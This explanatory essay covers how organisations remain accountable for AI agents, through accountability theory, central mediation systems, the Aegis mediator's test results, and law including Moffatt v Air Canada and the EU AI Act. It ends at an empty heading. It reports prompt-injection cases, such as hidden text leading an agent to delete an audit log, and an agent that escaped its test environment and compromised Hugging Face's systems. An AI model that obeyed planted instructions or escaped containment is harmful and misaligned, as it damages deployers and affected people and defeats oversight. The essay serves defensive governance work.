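# Delegating work to AI agents while the organisation stays accountable: what central mediation adds and what it undermines

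## What does it mean for an organisation to answer for what its AI agents do?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as making payments, sending emails or changing code. Businesses and public bodies now give agents work that their staff used to do, often without anyone approving each step. The organisation that puts an agent to work is called the deployer, whether or not it built the agent, and it still has to answer for the results. A common approach is central mediation, in which every agent gets its identity, permissions, checks and records from one place that the organisation runs. This gives the organisation more control over its agents. Whether it also makes the organisation more answerable to others depends on what answering for something involves.

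A retailer might have 200 refund agents, each handling 300 requests a day. An agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the request fits the returns policy, pays any refund due and writes the reply. The agents settle 60,000 requests a day, or one every 1.4 seconds around the clock. If they get one request in a thousand wrong, 60 customers a day receive the wrong amount or a refusal they did not deserve.

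### How freely an agent acts and how far it reaches

Definitions of an agent vary, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. It distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its action-space. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide how to pursue its goal, and depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, and depends on its tools and its permissions on them. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller action-space than one that can also write to it.

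Operational autonomy is an agent's freedom to act without a person approving each action. It is lowest when a person reviews and approves every action. It is higher when the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can step in at any time. It is higher still when the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. It is highest when the agent finishes the task alone and people at most audit it afterwards.

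An agent can have a lot of autonomy and little reach, or the reverse. A refund agent that works through every request unaided but can only draft a recommendation has plenty of autonomy and little reach. If it had access to the payment system but a clerk had to approve each transfer, it would have plenty of reach and little autonomy. Both can also vary by task for the same agent. IMDA describes a ticketing agent at Dayos, a Singapore automation company. Dayos scored each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and waits for an engineer to approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

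All of these settings are human choices, often made by different people. The person who writes the instructions shapes how autonomously the agent acts, and someone else may issue the credentials that determine what it can access.

### What accountability requires

Corporate documents use "accountability" for almost anything praiseworthy. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about European institutions, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrower meaning that an observer could check against the facts. In his definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the party to whom the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

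Suppose a retailer's AI agent turns down a valid refund claim and the customer goes to an ombudsman. The retailer is the actor and the ombudsman is the forum. The ombudsman can ask why another customer with the same complaint got a refund, and can reject the retailer's explanation. A press release about the retailer's commitment to fairness would not count as an account, because nobody could demand it and it addresses nobody in particular. Bovens insists that the actor must face possible consequences, since otherwise it is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone.

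Control is a wider idea than accountability. An organisation can control conduct through orders, budgets and permissions set in advance, without explaining anything to a forum. A spending limit on a refund agent is a useful control, but the customer with the rejected claim learns nothing from it.

An organisation can answer for what its agents do only if it keeps records of their actions. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe an agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing something it should have withheld. Without trustworthy evidence, nobody can establish what happened, whether it complied with policy, or who or what was responsible, so they conclude that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable. That seems right, but they define accountability only as an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility.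 This falls short of Bovens's definition, because a retailer could keep flawless logs, have its own staff audit them every week, and still owe no explanation to any customer.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) distinguishes several senses of responsibility: causing an outcome, holding a role that carries duties, and being a fair target for praise or blame. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair harm. It can be one consequence of accountability, but a company can also pay without explaining anything, as when it settles a claim and admits nothing.

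The agent cannot be the actor in Bovens's relationship, at least for now. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that a human operator makes decisions knowing that they may lose their job or standing for misconduct, whereas an AI system has neither to lose. Engineers can retrain the system or shut it down, but these are repairs rather than sanctions, and the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it.

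### Many hands

There are usually many such people. At the retailer, one team wrote the returns policy and another picked the model. An engineer connected the payment system, a manager set the refund limit, and an executive approved the launch. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the same difficulty in government the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought it a mistake to place all the responsibility on the most senior person or to spread it over the whole group. He preferred to ask what each individual caused, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

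A forum can often avoid the sorting by treating the organisation as a single actor and holding it to account for the collective outcome. Bovens notes that courts and regulators often do this. It is usually enough for a customer who wants a refund.

Holding only the organisation responsible works less well for preventing the next mistake. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that it makes all members equally to blame or equally excused, whatever each of them did, which weakens the incentive to take care. Blaming individuals also has a limit, because the harm can exceed what they could fairly bear, even together. Thompson proposes giving named overseers the job of monitoring how the organisation works and changing it, or recommending changes, where its structure is likely to produce failures. It is then clear whom to blame if they neglect that job. Overseers need both independence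 and inside knowledge, but Thompson concedes that these conflict, since people learn an organisation's weak points largely by depending on colleagues within it.

In companies that deploy agents, the rough counterpart is the named owner, the person who answers for a given agent inside the organisation. The comparison holds only if the owner can get the agent's design changed, since otherwise the owner may simply be the person who takes the blame.

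Agents can also add to the number of parties involved in an outcome. In an example from IMDA, a customer-support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. One agent could promise a customer a refund that the other refuses, even though each is pursuing the goal it was given. Any fault lies in the decision to run the two together without settling which should prevail.

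### The responsibility gap, and the decision to deploy

In a many-hands case, there are people who are responsible, but it is hard to work out who did what. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's designers had made mistakes.

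Andreas Matthias argued more radically in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be no responsible person to find. He starts from the principle that people answer only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An operator who uses an ordinary machine as specified accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because nobody can specify in advance what it will do.

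Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Matthias also does not think supervision can always close the gap. Some machines act too fast for a person to follow. Others exist because no expert is available, and would be unnecessary if an expert could check each one.

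*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. Neither the developer nor the user who instructed the agent can predict what it will do, because it may make an error or follow instructions that an outsider has planted in the material it reads. The argument applies less well to language models, because Matthias relied heavily on machines that alter themselves while working, whereas a language model, as DeBardeleben observes, often keeps information from one call to the next only if developers build that in. The agent is still unpredictable, but a deployer has a weaker case for saying that the system changed after it went into service.

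Lauwaert and Oimann argue, against Matthias, that responsibility does not require control over events once they are under way. Suppose a driver who knows they have epilepsy sets off anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the wheel during the seizure, yet most people would hold them responsible because they knew the risk and chose to drive. A deployer is in much the same position. The retailer cannot know which of today's 60,000 requests will go wrong, but it chose to run the agents knowing the kinds of error to expect: overpayments, wrongful refusals, and one customer's details sent to another.

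Proponents of this reply accept that a gap may remain where nobody foresaw the harm and nobody should have foreseen it. The gap looks small for refunds, but it grows with the range of actions the agent can take, since an agent with access to many systems can do kinds of damage that nobody listed.

An agent's conduct can depend heavily on human decisions even when nobody directs it. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, an agent escaped its test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking roughly 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben notes that no person directed each step, but that OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. A forum can question OpenAI about each of these decisions.

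Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that AI harm leaves an abundance of responsible people. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if they causally contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows the case of a lorry driver who, by bad luck, runs over a child. The driver deserves no blame, but he owes the parents an explanation, and it would be appalling for him to walk away as though the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener offers this view as the best account of such cases and admits that his argument is not conclusive. The view suits accountability in Bovens's sense, where the duty to explain does not depend on proof of fault. It also raises Thompson's problem again, because when six people each owe a customer part of an explanation, the customer may well get none.

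### Why organisations turn to a centre

Central mediation routes agents' identities, permissions, actions and records through one system or body that the organisation controls. Within it, a mediator receives an agent's request, checks it against policy (rules such as a spending limit), and then allows it, blocks it or escalates it, which means holding the action until a person decides. A registry lists the agents with their permissions and owners, and an audit record stores each agent's requests, the decision on each, who made it, and what happened next.

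Central mediation becomes more attractive as agents become faster and more numerous. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply across an organisation without central management, and accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) want every problem to have a clear owner, but find it difficult to oversee each agent and its decisions. They fear that agents will keep setting themselves tasks with nobody able to stop them. Software can at least keep pace with the agents. Nian and colleagues report that checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records of them adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

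In Bovens's terms, though, nearly all of this is control. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to the England of William I, who in 1085 required property holders to give a count of what they possessed, for listing in the Domesday Books. They answered to the king, and it was only much later that authorities came to answer to citizens. A registry of agents is closer to the king's survey, because it tells management which agents the retailer has. For the retailer to become more answerable, someone outside the centre has to be able to use that information to question it, and the retailer has to face possible consequences for its answer.

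### What the retailer must be able to explain

Different forums ask for different information and judge it by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Legal duties vary by place, but a retailer that takes accountability seriously would need at least the following.

| Forum | What the retailer must be able to tell it | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whether an agent or a person decided; the facts and the rule behind the decision; who can reconsider it | A complaint, a legal claim, lost custom |
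| Regulator | How often this error occurred and whom it affected; which limits applied at the time and who approved them; when the retailer noticed and what it did; evidence that an outsider can check | An investigation, a fine, an order to change or stop |
| Board | How many agents are running and what each can do; who owns them; how much money they pay out and how much goes astray; who can stop them, and how quickly | New limits, withdrawal of the agents, dismissal of managers |

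The board is a forum when it questions the managers who run the agents, but part of the actor when the regulator questions the company. It also has the easiest access to whatever the centre records, while the customer has the least and, over a single small refund, little power to impose consequences. Bovens had a similar doubt about the panels through which public bodies report to their clients, because such panels often lack the means to judge or impose sanctions. The retailer could therefore give its board a full account every month while a customer whose claim an agent rejected gets a form reply from that same agent.

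## How does a central mediator handle an agent's request?

A customer returns a coat and asks the retailer for £180 back. The refund agent concludes that the claim is valid and tries to pay. The retailer lets the agent pay only up to £100 without approval, so the mediator has to hold this refund until a person approves it.

### One refund, step by step

The agent tries to pay a refund by making a tool call, which *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes as a tool's name and its arguments. Here the tool issues refunds, and the arguments are the order number, the amount and the card to credit. Software wrapped around the tool intercepts the call and sends it to the mediator while the agent waits.

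The mediator first checks which agent is calling. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes how a system built by Oswal and Cadeddu's company, Aurite AI, does this. The platform that runs the agent checks facts the agent cannot choose, such as where it is running and under which account, and issues a credential that expires within minutes. The mediator relies on that credential and ignores any name the agent gives in its message. Organisations often take the shortcut of lending the agent an employee's login, but the logs then record the agent's actions as the employee's. Even a proper credential proves only which program is calling, so the agent would still pass if someone had replaced one of its components.

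The mediator then checks the agent's entry in the registry. IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that one central system issue and track these identities with their permissions. The refund agent's entry might name the head of customer service as its owner and list the tools it may use. If someone has switched the agent off, the mediator refuses the request at this step. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks the off switch on every request, so switching an agent off takes effect at its next action instead of when its credential expires. The system also refuses any type of action that nobody has defined, and shows operators what the agent attempted so that they can decide whether to define it.

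IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If an agent acts for a manager who may refund customers up to £500, it can refund no more than £500, even with approval. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, extends this to chains of agents: the last agent has only the permissions that everyone before it also has. If the refund agent hands the payment to a payments agent that can normally send anyone £10,000, the payments agent can still refund this customer no more than £500. Tallam notes that existing authorisation software typically checks only the most recent caller, so it would apply the £10,000 limit here.

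In the design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), the mediator then applies the policy by sending the agent's identity, the user's identity, the tool, the arguments and some facts about the session to a policy engine, which is software that evaluates written rules. The retailer might allow refunds of up to £100, escalate those between £100 and £500, and block larger ones and any that don't go to the card that paid for the goods. The coat refund is £180 to the original card, so the mediator escalates it.

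*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source mediator, Aegis, that keeps the agent paused during an escalation. Aegis checks every two seconds for the reviewer's answer and stops waiting after five minutes. The reviewer sees the tool, the full arguments and the signs of risk that led to the hold, and clicks to allow or block. If no reviewer is available, IMDA advises denying the action by default.

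Suppose a supervisor approves the refund. The payment system accepts instructions only from a caller with the right key, and in a careful design the agent never holds that key. The mediator, or a small proxy running beside the agent, adds the key to the approved call and sends it on. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a healthcare organisation that ran nine agents for 90 days with credential proxies. Oswal and Cadeddu's mediator instead returns its decision to the agent, which then proceeds or stops. This is simpler, but a refusal takes effect only if the software around the agent enforces it.

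The payment system pays the £180 and sends a confirmation. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* treats such responses as untrusted too, because text returned by a tool can contain planted instructions. Its gateway can limit the size of a response and label its source before the agent reads it.

Finally, the mediator stores a record. According to *No Decision Without a Record*, the record holds the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that links the request to the record. With the approval and the outcome added, the entry for the coat might look like this.

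| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | R-20417 |
| Agent and owner | Refund agent 112; head of customer service |
| Acting for | Customer-service manager, who may refund up to £500 |
| Request | Refund £180 to the card used for the purchase |
| Rules, policy version 14 | Original card: yes. Within £100: no. Within £500: yes |
| Decision | Escalated; supervisor approved after three minutes |
| Outcome | Payment system confirmed £180 |

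The retailer may raise the limit next month, and without the policy version nobody could later tell whether £180 needed approval on the day. Nian and colleagues show that leaving out a single required field can make it impossible to tell from the record whether an action complied, however many events the system logs. They also found that Aegis reliably records the agent that made a call but only part of the chain of agents and people behind it.

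### The principles behind the design

Most of this design is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried that a legitimate user might write a program to take control of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a panel's solution, the reference monitor. Whenever a user's program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do.

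Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. These requirements were hard to meet. On a Honeywell system of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended that check whenever the operating system was working on the program's behalf, so it was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the mechanism either, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

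Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protecting shared computers. One, called complete mediation, reads: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Another is to refuse access unless a rule permits it, which is why the retailer's policy ends by blocking everything else. A third is to keep the mechanism simple enough to inspect. Inspection is still necessary because ordinary users never try the unwanted paths that a flaw opens, so ordinary use does not reveal the flaw.

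Their glossary describes the principal, the entity to which a system grants authority, as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". This sense of accountability is much narrower than Bovens's. It means that the system can trace an action to an account, whether or not anyone has to explain the action to the customer.

Keeping the payment key away from the agent largely meets the requirement that the mediator always be invoked, at least for payments. Running the mediator separately, where the agent cannot change it, helps to make it tamper-proof. Keeping the mediator small is harder when a product combines a registry, a policy engine, a text scanner and an approvals screen, although its makers can keep the part that takes the decision small and separate. The rules also need checking. Aegis lets people write policies in ordinary language, which a language model turns into formal rules,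 so someone has to confirm that the rules match what the author meant.

### The case for controls outside the model

Microsoft's chief executive took up the old principle in October 2026 in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. Nadella (2026) observes that engineers can trace the behaviour of traditional software to a particular piece of code but cannot do this for an AI model. Organisations nonetheless give models access to sensitive data and let them take important actions. He argues that a model provider's assurances do not relieve the organisation of responsibility for the consequences.

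Nadella proposes treating models as companies treat powerful insiders, who can make mistakes or be compromised without being malicious. Companies give such people an identity, limit their privileges and log what they do. Nadella recommends using models to test one another, but warns that this can end with one opaque model monitoring another. The controls on what a model can access and do must therefore sit outside it, where it cannot bypass or tamper with them. An authorised person should also be able to stop the model mid-task.

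Microsoft sells controls of this kind, so Nadella is also making the case for its products. IMDA lists one of them, Microsoft Entra Agent ID, as an example of a company identity system extended to agents. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a control system for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The system gives each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score between 0 and 1,000, which falls when the agent breaks a rule. It checks each call against policy, inspects what tools send back, and keeps a log that it can add to but not alter.

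Oswal and Cadeddu also have a product to sell, but their argument holds up regardless. They point out that even a perfectly well-behaved model can have more authority than anyone intended, because the people who deploy it decide what it can access. If someone set a refund limit at £10,000 by mistake, for example, a better model would not correct it.

Keeping models out of the controls altogether is harder. A fixed rule can cap a refund at £100, but it cannot recognise an abusive reply to a customer. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can work best for risks like harmful content, which takes many forms. A mediator that uses a model for such checks brings back some of the opacity that worries Nadella, so the retailer would do well to keep its payment limits in fixed rules.

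### Four places to put a refund limit

The retailer could put its £100 limit in any of four places.

| Place | How the limit works there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agent's written instructions include the limit | The model may fail to follow it |
| Agent's own code | The agent's program rejects larger payments before sending them | The team that builds the agent can change or remove the check |
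| Network gateway | The gateway lets the agent reach the payment system or does not | The gateway does not check the amount or the recipient |
| Mediator | The mediator compares the amount and recipient of each payment with the policy | Every agent needs extra set-up and depends on the mediator |

The prompt is the easiest place to put a limit on an agent, but also the least dependable. IMDA prefers fixed limits enforced by the system, especially for riskier actions, and notes that different users tend to write prompt-based safeguards differently. With 200 refund agents, the retailer could easily end up with several versions of the same limit.

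A check in the agent's own code is firmer, since the program applies it whatever the model produces. Oswal and Cadeddu still consider it structurally the weakest arrangement, because the same team maintains the check and the agent, in the same release and under the same deadlines. They think it is enough when an agent has a small, fixed set of actions and works within one organisation's systems, and when the organisation will never have to justify the agent's decisions to an outsider. A refund agent no longer meets the last condition once a customer disputes a decision.

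A network gateway is independent of that team, but it cannot distinguish a refund of £18 from one of £18,000, because both travel by the same route to the same payment system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives a similar example from software operations, where one command sets how many copies of a service are running. Setting the number to ten is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the service down. A list of permitted tools cannot separate the two, because the harm depends on the number given to the command.

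A mediator that reads the arguments in each request can tell requests apart, and the finance team can lower the limit for all 200 agents by changing one rule. Oswal and Cadeddu report that an agent connected to their mediator needs several times as much code as an equivalent agent without it. Most of that code is reusable, so the tenth agent takes a small fraction of the effort of the first. Each agent also needs a companion program to obtain its credentials, which they call the biggest obstacle to adoption they have met. If the mediator goes down, every agent that depends on it stops.

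### Observing an action and blocking it

Many companies already use monitoring products such as Langfuse and Arize to record what their agents do. Yuan and colleagues distinguish this from control with an example in which someone asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and an instruction hidden in the feedback leads the agent to issue a database command that would delete the audit log. A monitoring product can record the command only after the agent has attempted it, whereas a mediator can stop it before it runs.

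Observation can be enough when mistakes are easy to reverse. Dayos, the Singapore company whose agent resolves password resets without an engineer, has a reviewer audit a sample of those tickets biweekly. The company reasons that it can correct any error without lasting damage. A refund is harder to reverse because the retailer would have to ask the customer for the money back, and an email containing someone's personal details is even harder to reverse than a refund.

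The mediator needs to record the requests it blocks as well as those it allows. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. If the record contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or a second attempt at a forbidden one. Records of refusals can also show the organisation where its rules are incomplete. If the refund agents keep trying to issue store credit and the mediator keeps refusing because nobody has defined that action, the retailer learns that its staff overlooked something customers want.

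### How Aegis performed in tests

The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds that Nian and colleagues reported comes from earlier tests of Aegis by Yuan and colleagues. Two researchers worked on both papers. Aegis connects to 14 software frameworks for building agents. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, including nested text, and scans it for 22 patterns associated with attacks or leaks. It then applies the organisation's policies. It allows low-risk and medium-risk calls, holds high-risk calls for a person to review, and blocks calls that violate a policy.

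Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis with 48 attacks based on published techniques. Twenty-two were malicious database commands or instructions planted in text, and the rest included attempts to read sensitive files or send data out. Aegis blocked all 48 before they took effect. They then ran 500 harmless calls, such as database queries and file reads. Aegis wrongly stopped six (1.2%), all queries containing an "or" condition that resembled one used in attacks. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls.

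The delay is the most reassuring result, because nobody would notice it next to the one to thirty seconds a language model typically takes to respond. At 60,000 refund requests a day and one check per request, the retailer's mediator would spend about eight minutes a day on checks. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) measured even less, about 0.17 milliseconds for its full set of checks on one request, and Microsoft reports less than a millisecond for evaluating typical rules. The Aegis figure includes sending the call to the mediator and getting an answer, which probably accounts for much of the difference. None of these figures includes the time a person takes to approve something.

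The perfect score against attacks is much weaker evidence. A mediator that missed 6% of attacks would still stop 48 in a row about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes a random sample, but Yuan and colleagues chose known techniques, largely in the same categories as the patterns that Aegis looks for, and they acknowledge that it may miss new variants. Anderson made a similar point in 1972 about teams that test computers by trying to break into them. Such a team can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security is still unknown.

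False alarms could matter more to the retailer than attacks. If Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of 60,000 daily requests, it would hold up 720 valid ones, twelve times the 60 errors a day that the agents make in the earlier example. The real rate could be very different, because refund calls do not look like database queries and the retailer could adjust the pattern that caused the false alarms. The retailer would need to measure the rate on its own traffic and test its own policy, since the attack tests covered malicious commands, not whether a £180 refund reaches a supervisor.

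### What a mediator cannot see

A mediator can detect only the actions that pass through it. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that anyone who can call a model over the internet can create an agent, so a registry that relies on voluntary registration lists mainly the agents of people who follow the rules. They suggest comparing several sources, such as program code, running software and issued credentials, and investigating any discrepancies. They have built a tool to scan for unregistered agents but have not yet connected it to their running system.

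Agents inside a vendor's software pose a similar problem, because they may act on the vendor's systems without sending a request to the organisation's mediator. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines such agents to the vendor's product by default. This limits the damage they can do elsewhere, but MSD still depends on the vendor to report what happens inside the product.

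A series of steps can also cause harm even when the policy permits each one. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam describes two agents that each retrieve a data set they are allowed to use, and a third that combines the two sets. The combination may reveal something that neither set reveals alone, even if nobody intended harm. Tallam cites research in which attacks that relied on individually harmless steps succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

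A mediator can do better if it tracks what has already happened. For example, it could stop an agent from emailing outsiders after the agent has read confidential files. Tallam cites a system that tracks how each result depends on earlier ones, which raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%. Someone still has to work out in advance which combinations of actions are harmful and write rules for them.

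Poor judgement within the rules is the hardest problem for a mediator to detect. Suppose the refund agents misread a new returns policy and overpay by £5 on one request in ten. Every payment is below the £100 limit and goes to the right card, so the mediator allows them all, and the retailer loses £30,000 a day. A limit on total daily refunds might eventually catch the error.

Wrongful refusals are even harder to catch, because a refusal involves no payment. If the agent had wrongly rejected the claim for the coat, it would not have called the refund tool, so the mediator would have had no amount or recipient to check. The customer would have received a polite email, and even if that email had also gone through the mediator, the mediator would probably have found nothing in it that broke a rule.

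## What do law and official guidance require of the deployer?

If an agent wrongly rejects a customer's claim, the customer can take the retailer to court. The court has to decide whether the agent's conduct counts as the retailer's own (attribution) and whether the retailer broke a legal duty.

### An airline answers for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, after the chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information about refunds. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot said that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but a page it linked to said they could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt paid full fare and applied within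 the 90 days, but the airline would not refund the difference.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

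Moffatt also had to prove negligent misrepresentation, because attribution alone did not make Air Canada liable. This required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

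Air Canada also produced very little evidence. It did not say what kind of chatbot it used or supply the contract terms it relied on. It did not show what the bereavement fare would have been either, although it was best placed to know. The tribunal inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 a flight.

The ruling is a modest precedent. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The law scholar Steve Hedley, introducing the case to colleagues in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The tribunal's reasoning also applies more readily to statements on a company's own website than to an agent working inside other companies' systems.

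Courts may hold suppliers responsible too. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could sue Workday, which supplies screening software to employers, on the theory that the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. In 2025 the court let the age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants as well. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

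### California rules out one defence

California has legislated against the kind of argument that the tribunal heard in Moffatt. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose instructions hidden in a message lead a refund agent to email a customer's address to a stranger. If the customer sues in California, the retailer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. The retailer can still dispute that the email caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that the software supplier was partly at fault.

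The section does not by itself make anyone liable. The California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316* (2025) discusses it alongside the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The customer would still have to prove a claim under that rule or another. *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems fair.

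Because the law leaves foreseeability open, part of Matthias's responsibility gap remains. A deployer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided for itself, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how specific the prediction has to be. A court that asks only about the general kind of harm, such as a leak caused by hidden instructions, will seldom find it unforeseeable.

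### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for deployers apply only to those using high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. A retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent it used to screen job applications probably would.

For that agent, *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, would require the retailer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The retailer would have to monitor the agent and tell applicants it was using one. If the retailer had reason to think the agent posed a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It would also have to keep the agent's automatically generated logs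 that it controlled for at least six months.

*Article 14* of the AI Act requires the provider to make this oversight possible. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility for this bias asymmetric. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of it, but the people who may develop it usually work for the deployer. A company that builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name can be both provider and deployer.

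A deployer also needs evidence that its oversight exists. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends being able to show who the named reviewer is, what they can decide, what triggers their intervention, where they escalate a problem, and what happened when the system went wrong. It warns that an organisation chart is not enough. A mediator's records could supply much of the recommended evidence.

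Most of these duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were behind schedule.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
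| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

Outside the public sector, the high-risk duties will cover a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The retailer could therefore launch its screening agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as the design stayed much the same. Keeping it the same could be hard, because companies often replace an agent's underlying model or connect the agent to new tools, and some of these changes may count as significant.

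An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone redesigning it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It says a provider's first task is a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A registry that lists only each agent's owner and permissions would leave out much of this.

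The rules already in force are lighter. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), companies' chatbots must now make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. Deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which replaced a stricter duty to ensure that staff understood it sufficiently. EU data-protection law still applies to the personal data that agents handle.

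The Act does not define "AI agent". A note by the law firm ECIJA, *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), reports that the Commission considers that agents can meet the Act's definition of an AI system. In *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, the Commission describes its regulatory thinking about agents as "only preliminary at this stage".

### The Commission's inquiries and the testing exemption

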